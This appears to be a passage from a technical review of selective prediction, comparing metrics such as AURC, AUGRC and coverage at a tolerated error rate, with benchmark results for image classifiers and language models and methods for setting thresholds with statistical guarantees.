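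EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest AUROC of all 523 models. The bell-curve calculation above would still give it some coverage at ε = 5%, because under that assumption errors keep getting rarer towards the top of the ranking. But this model made too many errors even where it was most confident. Coverage at a strict ε depends on the error rate among the most confident predictions, and a high error rate there may not show up in AUROC, which averages over the whole ranking.

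The same study found no general rule linking accuracy to how well confidence ranks errors. Larger, more accurate models had better AUROCs in the DLA family of networks, but AUROC got worse as models grew in the XCiT family. Training also mattered, with the largest gains coming from knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs.

Some of these reversals might disappear with a better score from the same model. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, usually improved AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot found that such rescaling rarely changes the ranking enough to matter. Dividing by a constant can reorder instances only when there are more than two labels, because the effect then depends on the probabilities of all the other labels. ImageNet has many labels,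 which may partly explain why the two results differ.

### Reversals among language models

In Cacioli's test of 20 language models, some curves rose as coverage shrank, some stayed flat and some fell. The 524 items covered six areas, including learning, attention and social cognition. The predictor score ranked answers the model kept above those it withdrew, and within each group it ranked answers the model bet on above those it didn't.

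Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rising curve. It was right on 92.7% of all items and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro's curve was essentially flat. It kept 96.6% of its answers, and its accuracy was almost identical on those it kept (94.3%) and those it withdrew (94.4%). DeepSeek-R1 had a falling curve. It mostly kept its wrong answers and withdrew its right ones.

In some of these comparisons, the less accurate model overtakes the more accurate one. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, 95.0%, but at 50% coverage its accuracy was about 94.6%. Sonnet 4.6 was 2.3 points less accurate overall but reached 97.7% at that coverage. Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of 0.539, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.717 for Sonnet 4.6.

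Which of the two is better for a user depends on the error limit. At ε = 5%, Gemini 3 Flash covers all 524 items, because it fails on 26 of them, just under 5%. At ε = 4%, Sonnet 4.6 covers at least 80% of the items, with an error rate of 3.4% at 80% coverage. Gemini's error rate is 4.6% or more at all three of the reduced coverages Cacioli tabulates (80%, 70% and 50%), even though it needs a ratio of only about 1.3 to qualify at ε = 4%, while Sonnet needs 1.9.

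The tabulated figures contain no case where a less accurate model has more coverage than DeepSeek-R1 at a fixed ε. Only two of the 20 models were less accurate, GPT-5.4 nano (79.6%) and Gemma 3 1B (60.3%). Both had lower error rates than DeepSeek-R1 at 50% coverage, but neither got below 14.7% at any tabulated coverage. That is DeepSeek-R1's ordinary error rate, so it covers everything once ε reaches 14.7%.

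These comparisons are rough because a coverage of exactly 50% or 80% usually splits a group of tied answers. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy rose by 12.6 points at 50% coverage even though its AUROC, 0.483, was below chance. Cacioli attributes this to the model's low overall accuracy, but the handling of ties could also have contributed. Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 differ in overall accuracy by only 12 items out of 524.

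The way Cacioli measured confidence may also have made the more accurate models look less predictable. The five models above 93% accuracy all had AUROCs of 0.617 or lower. Among the 14 models that passed Cacioli's validity screen, those that kept nearly all their answers had lower AUROCs, because most of their answers had the same score and couldn't be ranked against each other. A finer confidence measure might remove some of these reversals.

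Rafe and Das (2026) report coverage at ε = 5% directly and accept tied instances together in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. They compared models that choose from a fixed list of options, as software does when it decides whether to pay an invoice or where to send a customer's request. Some were specialised decision models, which return a probability for each option without generating text. The rest were general language models, whose probabilities they obtained both by asking the model to state them and by computing how likely it was to write each option.

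One test had 2,000 decisions from simulated workflows such as customer service and security incidents. Several reversals appeared:

| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | Coverage at ε = 5% | Coverage with a threshold from other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 74.1% | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, option likelihood | 73.3% | 42% | 41% |
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 73.2% | 13% | 17% |
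| Qwen3.6-27B, stated | 72.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Nimble-9B, an open decision model | 68.5% | 20% | 16% |

Qwen3.6-27B with option likelihoods covers more than three times as much as Gemma-4-31B with stated probabilities, although it is 0.8 points less accurate. The coverage gap is far larger than the statistical uncertainty, but the accuracy gap is negligible, so the models are roughly equal in accuracy and the predictor determines which has more usable coverage. The predictor's influence is clearest in the two Qwen rows, which use the same underlying model and differ in accuracy by less than a point, but have coverage of 42% and 4%.

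Nimble-9B has a larger accuracy deficit, a statistically significant 4.6 points against Jev, but covers 20% to Jev's 13%. However, the 95% intervals for the two coverages overlap almost completely, and when Rafe and Das choose the thresholds on separate data, Nimble-9B covers 16% and Jev 17%. Nimble-9B's coverage lead over Qwen3.6-27B with stated probabilities is firmer. Nimble-9B is 4 points less accurate, but its coverage interval of 9–26% lies above Qwen3.6-27B's 3–5%, and it still leads with the separately chosen thresholds.

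All these coverages are well below the ceilings, which are about 72% to 78% for the models in the table. The labels may be part of the reason. They come from three samples of a small language model's answers, and the dataset's makers found that a new sample from that model agreed with a reference built from its other samples only 73.5% of the time. Many of the recorded errors may therefore be random disagreements that are impossible to predict.

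In the other test, models sorted 600 customer requests into 150 categories, and one reversal had an accuracy gap of almost 17 points. Qwen3.6-27B with stated probabilities was 68.3% accurate and covered 69% of the requests at ε = 5%. Kev-9B, an open decision model, was 85.0% accurate and covered 61%. Qwen's coverage was close to its ceiling of 72%, so its predictor was nearly as good as B's in the example.

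Qwen's failures were easy to spot because most were formatting errors. In 160 of its 600 replies, it wrote the category in a format the software could not read. Rafe and Das gave each of these replies an equal probability for all 150 categories, which put them at the bottom of the ranking. Of the 440 readable replies, about 93% were right. The reversal holds for anyone using that software, but with software that accepts more formats, Qwen's accuracy rises to 90.7% and it is no longer the less accurate model. Qwen's coverage also has a very wide interval, from 1% to 75%.

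### How common reversals are

In Rafe and Das's figures for ε = 5%, the less accurate combination of model and confidence source has the larger coverage in 36 of 225 pairs, or 16%. The workflow test has 16 combinations, which make 120 pairs, and 24 of those pairs show this reversal. The customer requests show it in 12 of 105 pairs.

Most of the 36 cases would not matter to a user, because the accuracies are close or neither model covers much. Only six have an accuracy gap of more than five points and at least 10% coverage for the less accurate model. Four of those six involve Qwen3.6-27B and its unreadable replies.

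In Cacioli's table, the less accurate model has the higher selective accuracy at 50% coverage in 30 of 190 pairs. That is also 16%, though for a slightly different question. The two rates probably match by coincidence, since both depend on which models the researchers chose and how close their accuracies were. In all but two of the 30 pairs, overall accuracy differs by no more than 4.2 points, and the two exceptions involve DeepSeek-R1. PredictaBoard's results also include crossing curves.

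When models differ widely in ability, the stronger one usually has the larger coverage. *SCOPE* (2026) studied language models acting as judges, which compare two answers and may decline to choose. At a 10% error limit on two benchmarks, coverage rose with the judge's capability. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports the same for judges that assess answers to factual questions. On two of the harder question sets, only the larger judges covered more than 80% of one model's answers at a 20% error limit, while a judge with 4 billion parameters covered less than 15%. On two easier sets, even the smallest judge covered nearly all the answers once the limit was 25%.

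Accuracy is therefore a reasonable first filter for choosing between models when the accuracy gap is large. When the models are within about five points of each other and ε is below the more accurate model's error rate, accuracy is a poor guide to which will cover more, so the user has to measure coverage for both.

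## Reducing a whole curve to one number or one cost

The makers of a benchmark can't know what error rate each user will tolerate, and someone developing a new predictor may have no particular user in mind. They can still score a model and its predictor as a pair, either by averaging the pair's performance over the whole risk-coverage curve or by assigning costs to errors and rejections and calculating the resulting cost of using the pair.

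### The area under the risk-coverage curve

AURC is the average selective error over all coverages. If eₖ is the selective error on the k highest-scoring of n instances, then:

AURC = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

A lower AURC is better. AUARC averages accuracy in the same way, so it equals 1 − AURC when every outcome is a success or a failure. In the ten-instance example, where the failures rank 4th, 8th and 10th, the AURC is 0.153 and the AUARC is 0.847.

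Franc and colleagues describe AURC as the quality a user can expect after picking a target coverage uniformly at random. Real users don't choose coverage that way, and hardly anyone sets up a model and a predictor to have the model handle only 2% of the work, but AURC gives that end of the curve as much weight as any other.

Tied scores affect the area too. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, averages over every order of the tied instances, so the result does not depend on how the test file is sorted. A model with the same confidence on every instance then has an AURC equal to its ordinary error rate.

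Joining the available points with straight lines makes a pair look better than it is, as Hanczar (2019) points out in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*. Suppose a predictor marks 40 instances "high" and 60 "low", and the model gets every "high" instance right and every "low" instance wrong. A straight line from 0% error at 40% coverage to 60% error at full coverage passes through 30% error at 70% coverage. But a user who reaches 70% coverage by accepting half of the "low" group at random gets 30 failures in 70 instances, an error rate of 43%.

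### Taking out the model's accuracy

Even a perfect predictor leaves some area under the curve, because the user has to accept failures once the successes run out. For a model of accuracy a on a large test set, this unavoidable area is:

AURC with a perfect predictor = (1 − a) + a·ln a

A perfect predictor's AURC is 0.050 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.005 for one that is right 90% of the time. Excess AURC subtracts this value from the actual AURC, so a perfect predictor scores zero whatever the model's accuracy. The example has only ten instances, so the best possible order gives 0.065 rather than 0.050, and the excess AURC is 0.088.

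Subtracting this area does not remove the effect of accuracy. Galil and colleagues compare two models that each give all their answers the same confidence, so neither predictor can rank the answers. The excess AURC is about 0.32 for the model with 20% accuracy and about 0.18 for the model with 80% accuracy.

A further step is to divide the improvement over random rejection by the largest improvement possible:

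normalised score = (random AURC − actual AURC) ÷ (random AURC − perfect AURC)

Random AURC is the model's ordinary error rate. The score is 0 for a predictor no better than chance, 1 for a perfect one, and negative for one that ranks instances backwards. In the example it is 0.62. The usual reason for normalising, given by Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, is that raw areas depend on the model and the dataset and are hard to interpret across models or datasets.

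Studies of language models often call a score like this the prediction-rejection ratio. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used it to score 16 ways of estimating uncertainty in five models, and capped rejection at 75% because nobody would deploy a system that rejects everything. The cap also removes the noisiest part of the curve, where few answers are accepted. The models' stated confidence, in words or numbers, scored 0.611 on questions with one right answer but only 0.262 on questions with several acceptable answers.

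Excess AURC and the prediction-rejection ratio grade the predictor, so like AUROC they cannot choose between pairs.

### Counting errors as a share of all instances

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed replacing selective error with what they call generalised risk. This is the share of all instances that are both accepted and wrong:

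generalised risk = coverage × selective error

If a user accepts 600 of 1,000 instances and the model fails on 30 of the accepted ones, selective error is 5% (30/600) and generalised risk is 3% (30/1,000). AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. It ranges from 0 to ½, and lower is better.

Straight lines between points are correct on this plot, because accepting a random half of a tied group adds half of its failures. With that convention, *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) derives that a failure at rank k, counting from 1, adds (n − k + ½) ÷ n² to the area. For the ten-instance example, the area is (6.5 + 2.5 + 0.5) ÷ 100, or 0.095. Averaging the ten values of generalised risk directly gives 0.110. The gap is half the error rate divided by n, so it is negligible on large test sets but can change a close comparison on a small one.

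For outcomes that are either successes or failures, AUGRC depends only on the model's accuracy a and the predictor's AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term is the penalty for ranking failures above successes, and the second is the AUGRC that would remain with a perfect predictor. AUGRC is half the probability that two randomly drawn instances are either both failures or a failure ranked above a success.

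### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues mainly object that AURC gives too much weight to failures near the top of the ranking. A failure ranked first is in the accepted set at every coverage, and it makes up a large fraction of that set when the set is small. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derive the exact weights in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. A failure's weight is −ln u in AURC and 1 − u in AUGRC, where u is the share of all instances ranked at or above it.

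| Place of the failure | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Top 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A failure at the 1% mark therefore counts 6.6 times as much as one in the middle under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC. In the ten-instance example, moving the failure in fourth place to first would more than double AURC, from 0.153 to 0.337, and raise AUGRC by about a third, from 0.095 to 0.125.

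These weights allow AURC to improve when accuracy and AUROC both get worse. Traub and colleagues show this with rankings of 20 predictions, and ten are enough:

| | Pair P | Pair Q |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the failures | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 7, 9 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.170 |
| Coverage at ε = 20% | 80% | 30% |
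| Coverage at ε = 10% | 0% | 30% |

Pair P has the better model and the better AUROC, but it has the worse AURC because it ranks a failure first. Whether this is a flaw in AURC depends on how many errors the user tolerates. A user who tolerates 20% errors should choose P, which has the better AUGRC. A user who tolerates 10% should choose Q, which has the better AURC, because P's top-ranked failure keeps the error rate high in every small accepted set.

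Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. It should respond to both the model's performance and the predictor's ranking. AUROC ignores the model's performance.
2. Improving one of these while the other stays fixed should always improve the metric. AURC fails this, as do excess AURC and the Brier score.
3. It should measure ranking by how many swaps separate the actual order from a perfect one, as AUROC does. AURC fails this too.
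4. It should work with any kind of predictor, including one separate from the model. The Brier score needs probabilities.
5. It should work with other measures of error besides right and wrong. AUROC does not.

By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five requirements. But the third requirement nearly determines that result in advance. A count of swaps weights swaps at the top and bottom of the ranking equally, so anyone who thinks mistakes at the top matter more has a reason to reject it. AURC's failure on the second requirement depends on using AUROC to measure ranking quality. Swapping a failure with a success ranked just below it always improves AURC, and so does turning a failure into a success.

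### How much the choice changes in practice

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, ranking them by each metric over 500 resamples of the test data. The top three changed with the metric on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable under each metric, so the changes came from the choice of metric, not chance.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they found a real case like P and Q. One system learned a score for when to withhold an answer. The other ran the network several times with random parts switched off, averaged the probabilities, and measured how spread out they were. The first system had better accuracy and AUROC, but the second had better AURC. The first system made 446 errors, and the four it was most confident about were enough to produce the early peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The images behind both systems' most confident errors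 were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC partly measured mistakes in the dataset.

In the same paper's rankings, the same score or group of tied scores comes first under both metrics on each of the six original test sets. Some scores lower down change rank, sometimes by a lot. For example, one moves from seventh place to second.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC. They tested software that sorts Android apps into safe and malicious and refers uncertain cases to an analyst. A confident error means that nobody checks a misclassified app, so they wanted a metric that emphasises such errors. They also pointed out that two predictors with equal AUROC can differ in how many confident errors they make. By the identity above, AUGRC cannot distinguish such predictors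 either when the models are equally accurate. They accepted that excess AURC still depends on the model's error rate, and reported it alongside a measure of the model's own performance. The two metrics ranked the methods in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91), so the choice mattered little in their data.

AUGRC is the safer default for a public benchmark, where a few wrong labels could otherwise decide a ranking. However, it is not very sensitive to performance at strict tolerances. Generalised risk can never exceed coverage, so the part of the curve below 20% coverage can add at most 0.02 to AUGRC, compared with 0.2 to AURC. A pair could fail on all of its most confident answers and be penalised only slightly. AURC is more useful when confident errors are the main worry and the evaluator has checked the labels of the highest-ranked failures.

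### AUGRC as an exchange rate

AUGRC combines accuracy and AUROC in a fixed formula, which determines how much a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. A model with accuracy 0.9 and AUROC 0.6 scores 0.041. A model with accuracy 0.8 scores better (0.036) if its AUROC is 0.9 and worse (0.044) if its AUROC is 0.85. The two models tie if the second has an AUROC of about 0.87.

The rate varies with accuracy:

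| Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC points worth one point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 21 |

Among very accurate models, a small lead in accuracy can therefore offset a larger gap in AUROC. In the last row, a tenth of a point of accuracy offsets about two points of AUROC.

Two pairs can also tie on AUGRC without being equally useful. If the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, the more accurate of the tied models covers 6% of instances at ε = 5% and the less accurate one covers 60%. At ε = 10%, the more accurate model covers 100% and the less accurate one covers 81%.

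When only the predictor changes, the model's accuracy is constant and AUGRC ranks the predictors exactly as AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) therefore does not use AUGRC as an independent check on AUROC. It also shows that a whole-curve result may not match the result at a particular threshold. In one comparison of two confidence scores from the same system, one had the higher AUROC, while the other was 8.2 percentage points ahead at the chosen operating point, although that gap was within the statistical uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same mismatch for AURC, where a method that does better at 50% to 70% coverage can have the better area and still be worse for a user who needs 80%.

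### Models A and B on every metric

Model A is 90% accurate with a useless predictor, and model B is 70% accurate with a perfect one.

| Metric | What it rewards | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| AUROC | Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Excess AURC | Mostly discrimination | 0.095 | 0 | B |
| Prediction-rejection ratio | Mostly discrimination | 0 | 1 | B |
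| AUARC | Both | 0.90 | 0.95 | B |
| AURC | Both | 0.10 | 0.05 | B |
| AUGRC | Both | 0.050 | 0.045 | B |
| Coverage at ε = 5% | Both | 0% | 73.7% | B |
| Coverage at ε = 10% | Both | 100% | 77.8% | A |

B's AURC is half of A's, but its AUGRC is only 10% better. B needs a nearly perfect predictor to keep that lead, because A has the better AUGRC if B's AUROC falls below 0.976. A is the better choice for anyone who can tolerate 10% errors, but neither area shows this.

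The excess and normalised versions of AURC mostly measure discrimination, but they also vary with accuracy and with where in the ranking the failures fall. Normalising AUGRC in the same way removes the effect of accuracy completely. The result is 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information to AUROC.

### When the areas favour the wrong forecaster

The two stock forecasters of Galil and colleagues show the opposite problem. The first is right 95% of the time with constant confidence. The second is right 40% of the time, with higher confidence whenever it is right. Here both areas favour the more accurate model, by a wide margin:

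| Metric | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.180 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.049 | 0 |
| Coverage at ε = 5% | 100% | 40% |
| Coverage at ε = 1% | 0% | 40% |

Galil and colleagues report an AURC of 0.12 for the second forecaster, but the formula for a perfect predictor gives 0.23. The first forecaster scores better with either value.

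The second forecaster scores worse on the area metrics because they average over coverages that no sensible investor would choose. Every trade it recommends beyond 40% coverage is a loss, so an investor would stop there. For an investor who can accept at most 1% bad trades, only the second forecaster is usable, and coverage at ε = 1% shows this directly. Galil and colleagues conclude that the right metric depends on the task, and that other examples would make coverage and AUROC look equally misleading.

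If the evaluator knows roughly which coverages matter, a partial area is a better summary. Galil and colleagues define one that averages selective error over only the required coverages, and Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC in the same way. The second forecaster's selective error is zero when averaged over coverages up to 40%, while the first's is still 5%.

### Putting a price on errors and rejections

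A user who can compare the harm of an error with the cost of a rejection does not need an average. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs ρ, then:

cost per instance = coverage × selective error + ρ × (1 − coverage)

If a wrong answer costs a firm $50 and a human check costs $10, ρ is 0.2. Model A's predictor is useless, so its user's best option is to accept everything, at a cost of 0.10 per instance, unless ρ is below 0.10, in which case rejecting everything is cheaper. Model B's user accepts the 70% that will succeed and rejects the rest, at a cost of 0.3ρ per instance. B is therefore cheaper whenever ρ is below one third. The second stock forecaster is cheaper than the first only if passing up a trade costs less than one twelfth of a bad trade.

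Hanczar recommends plotting cost against ρ, the cost of a rejection, which turns each operating point into a straight line. On this plot, accepting everything from A is a flat line at 0.10, and B's line rises from zero and crosses it at ρ = ⅓. A user who is unsure of ρ can see which model has the lower cost over the plausible range.

Averaging over costs can reverse the ranking that averaging over coverages gives. If every ρ from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the user picks the best threshold for each ρ, the average cost is 0.095 for A and 0.15 for B, even though B has the better AURC and AUGRC. The areas average over coverages as if coverage were arbitrary, whereas a user who knows ρ can choose the coverage that suits each model.

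### How a cost relates to a tolerated error rate

With these costs, Chow's rule is to reject an instance when its chance of error is at least ρ. If the predictor's scores are calibrated probabilities of success, that means accepting only scores above 1 − ρ. If they aren't, the evaluator can calculate the cost at every threshold and take the lowest. In the ten-instance example with ρ = 0.2, accepting scores above 0.80 costs 0.22 per instance, which is worse than rejecting everything (0.20). The best threshold in hindsight accepts three instances and costs 0.14.

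Franc and colleagues prove that minimising cost, maximising coverage under an error limit, and minimising error under a floor on coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy. When all the probabilities are known, the user ranks instances by their chance of error, accepts those below a threshold, and may have to randomise for those exactly at it. The strategies differ only in the threshold, which is ρ when minimising cost and depends on the whole distribution of instances in the other two formulations.

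ρ and ε are therefore not interchangeable. The user in the example should accept three instances with ρ = 0.2, but can accept seven with ε = 20%. The four extra instances have an error rate of 25%, which is too high when each rejection costs only 0.2. They are still allowed under ε because it limits only the average error rate over all seven instances, whereas ρ limits the error rate of the additional ones.

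The same difference can change which model is better. At ρ = 0.2, B has the lower cost per instance (0.06, compared with 0.10 for A), but at ε = 10%, A has the higher coverage (100%, compared with 78% for B).

Users cannot always state ρ. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may have different physical units, such as harm to patients and hours of staff time. An error limit avoids converting between them, which helps explain why people often use one. But a limit also implies a trade-off between errors and rejections, and the user may never notice what it is.

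### Measures for a single operating point

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, propose three measures for cases where the user has not settled on a cost. The values below are for the ten-instance example with seven instances accepted:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nonrejected accuracy | Successes as a share of accepted instances | 0.857 |
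| Classification quality | Accepted successes plus rejected failures, as a share of all instances | 0.80 |
| Rejection quality | Ratio of failures to successes among rejected instances, divided by the same ratio among all instances | 4.7 |

These measures were designed to compare rejection rules for a fixed model, where ranking by classification quality is the same as ranking by cost at ρ = ½. Classification quality can mislead when used to compare different models, because it gives as much credit for rejecting a failure as for accepting a success. A model that always fails would have a perfect classification quality of 1 if its predictor rejected everything.

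Condessa and colleagues also work out when one operating point beats another whatever ρ is, provided a rejection costs no more than an error. This holds if both points reject equally many instances, accept equally many successes, or accept equally many failures. In other cases there is a break-even value:

break-even ρ = difference in accepted failures ÷ difference in accepted instances

The point with more rejections has the lower cost when the cost of a rejection is below that value. In the example, the value is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, for the point with three accepted instances compared with the point with seven. The same formula can compare points from different models, and it gives the value of one third for models A and B.

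### Errors with unequal costs

All of these scores treat every error as equally bad. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own error penalty, L, so that a wrong medication dose counts for more than a slip in a practice algebra problem. Half of the questions are answerable, and the model should refuse the other half, for example because information is missing. A correct answer or a proper refusal earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and refusing an answerable question loses C, which they set to 2.

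A model with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right should answer an answerable question when that chance is at least (L − C) ÷ (1 + L). With C = 2, this threshold is about 73% when L is 10 and 97% when L is 100. This is Chow's rule again, with ρ = (1 + C) ÷ (1 + L), except that the threshold now varies from question to question.

Lei and colleagues scored 20 language models by the area under a curve of average utility, normalised to run from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on the answerable questions, 75%, but scored only 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823, with an accuracy of 62%. Three models with accuracies within half a percentage point of each other had scores ranging from 0.748 to 0.820.

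Much of this gap reflects how often the models refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and such questions make up half of the test. The order might be different for a user whose questions nearly all have answers. The ranking also depends on C, the penalty for refusing. It was fairly stable for C between 0.5 and 4, but changed noticeably at 8 and above and substantially at 16 and above. The penalties for errors are also rough, since language models judged how severe the errors were. The models' ranking of 1,500 questions by severity had a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking from 25 human annotators.

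### Choosing a metric

The choice depends on what the evaluator knows about the user:

| What is known | Metric |
|---|---|
| A tolerated error rate | Coverage at that ε |
| A fixed capacity for rejected work | Lowest selective error at or above the coverage it requires |
| The relative cost of errors and rejections | Cost per instance at the best threshold |
| Only a plausible range of coverages or costs | The average over that range, with the curve |
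| Nothing about the user, comparing pairs | AUGRC, with accuracy and AUROC beside it |
| Nothing about the user, comparing predictors for one model | AUROC, with coverage at a strict ε |

If AURC and AUGRC rank two pairs differently, the evaluator should look at the highest-ranked failures before choosing a pair. If those failures are mislabeled, AUGRC is the better guide. If they are real and the user needs a very low error rate, they are a reason to reject the pair that made them.

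## Checking that the error rate and the ranking hold on new instances

Coverage at a tolerated error rate ε measures how a pair did on one set of instances. A user who sets a threshold cares about new instances, and the test-set coverage usually overstates how well the pair will do on them. The evaluator chose the threshold after seeing the outcomes, so the score includes any luck in the ranking.

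### Giving the threshold its own data

The effect can be large. Model A is right 90% of the time and has a useless predictor, so its true coverage at ε = 5% is zero. But on a test set of 100 instances, there is a 39% chance that the 20 instances ranked highest include at most one failure, in which case the evaluator reports a coverage of 20% or more. With 1,000 instances, the chance of reporting a coverage of at least 20% falls to about 1%.

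The remedy is to use three separate sets of instances:

- one to train the predictor
- one to choose the threshold
- one to report coverage and selective error at that threshold, without adjusting it

An evaluator with few labelled instances can rotate which ones are used to choose the threshold and which are used to check it. Rafe and Das split their 600 customer requests into five parts and chose the threshold for each part using the other four.

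Their October 2026 benchmark printed coverage both ways, with the threshold chosen on the scored decisions and with it chosen on separate data. Neither author sells any of the systems. Both work at Texas State University, and they declare no affiliation with the developers of any model they tested. These are some of the results for the 2,000 workflow decisions at ε = 5%:

| Model and source of confidence | Coverage, threshold from the same data | Coverage, threshold from separate data | Error rate with the separate threshold | 95% upper limit on that error rate |
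|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-9B | 12% | 2% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Jev | 13% | 17% | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| Nimble-9B | 20% | 16% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, option likelihood | 28% | 38% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, option likelihood | 42% | 41% | 4.9% | 6.4% |

Kev-9B's coverage fell from 12% to 2% because the threshold set on separate data was much stricter. Only about 40 decisions were accepted, all of them correct, so a user would have avoided errors but handed over almost no work. The threshold probably changed so much because Kev-9B's error rate stays near 5% over a wide range of thresholds, so a few extra failures in the data used to set the threshold can move it a long way.

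Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, went over the error limit, though its coverage rose by ten points. Anyone who saw only the two coverage figures would think the separate threshold had helped, so an evaluator should always report the error rate next to the coverage.

Measuring the error rate on separate data removes the optimism from the reported figure, but it doesn't keep the rate within ε. A threshold fitted right up to that limit leaves no margin, so the error rate on new data exceeds ε about half the time. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity 1,000 short voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. For each language, they fitted a threshold to 5% error on a random half of the items and applied it to the other half, repeating this 200 times. The error rate on the second half averaged 5.1%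 to 5.2%, but it exceeded 5% in 49% to 53% of the individual cases.

### Methods that give a guarantee

A user who needs the error rate to stay within ε has to leave a margin for chance. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a scan that sets this margin with an upper confidence limit:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strict to loose.
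2. At each threshold, count the accepted instances n and the failures among them e.
3. Find the upper limit, which is the highest true error rate at which e or fewer failures in n would still have a probability of at least δ.
4. Move down the list until the upper limit first exceeds ε, and use the last threshold that passed.

With δ = 10%, the chosen threshold keeps the true selective error within ε for at least 90% of the threshold sets a user might draw. The formula printed in the paper has the error rate where the number of errors should be, so an implementation needs to correct it.

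The scan needs no correction for the number of thresholds it tries. It can end on a threshold whose true error rate is above ε only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds only if the user fixes the list before seeing the outcomes. The starting point also matters. With ten accepted instances and no failures, the upper limit on the error rate at δ = 10% is still 21%, so a scan that starts there stops at once if ε is lower.

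Learn then Test, a more general framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and others, tests each candidate threshold by trying to reject the hypothesis that its selective error is above ε. The p-value is the chance of seeing e or fewer failures among n accepted instances if the error rate were exactly ε. The scan is one version of this framework. Another version tests every candidate at level δ divided by the number of candidates, a Bonferroni correction. It can still accept thresholds further down the ranking when failures near the top would stop the scan, but it needs more data. With 50 candidates, ε = 5% and δ = 10%, a threshold with no failures needs 122 accepted instances to pass, compared with 45 under the scan.

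Rafe and Das applied the Bonferroni version with these settings. On the customer requests, Jev's coverage was 93% with an ordinary separate threshold and 53% with the guaranteed one. With the guaranteed threshold, its error rate was 0.9%, so the margin was much larger than this model needed. On the workflow decisions, the best guaranteed coverage was 16%, for Qwen3.6-27B with option likelihoods, and most models had no guaranteed coverage. Gemma-4-31B with option likelihoods had none on either test because nearly all its likelihoods were close to 1, so no threshold on the list could separate its decisions.

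Conformal risk control is designed to give a weaker guarantee, that the error limit holds on average over the threshold sets a user might draw. The original method works only if the loss moves in one direction as the threshold rises, which selective error doesn't do. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces that requirement with a condition on stability, measured by how much the loss changes when one instance is added to or removed from the threshold data. The method takes the largest valid coverage, as in the scoring procedure, but uses an error limit of ε − β instead of ε, where β measures the instability.

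β is small when the predictor ranks well, because the running error rate then crosses ε once and moves away from it. It is large when the error rate hovers around ε, since removing a single instance can then shift the threshold far down the ranking. In practice the user estimates β by resampling the threshold data. Angelopoulos leaves a proof for that estimate to future work, so the guarantee isn't exact once β is an estimate.

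The same paper compares the methods on ImageNet photographs. The model was a standard image classifier, ResNet-152, with its highest class probability as the predictor score. The target was 90% accuracy on accepted images, with 1,000 images for choosing the threshold, and the experiment used 100 resamplings of the data:

| Method | What it controls | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Largest valid coverage, no correction | Average error, up to β | Just under 90% |
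| Largest valid coverage at ε − β | Average error | Slightly above 90% |
| Learn then Test, δ = 10% | Error in at least 90% of threshold sets | Well above 90%, and more variable |

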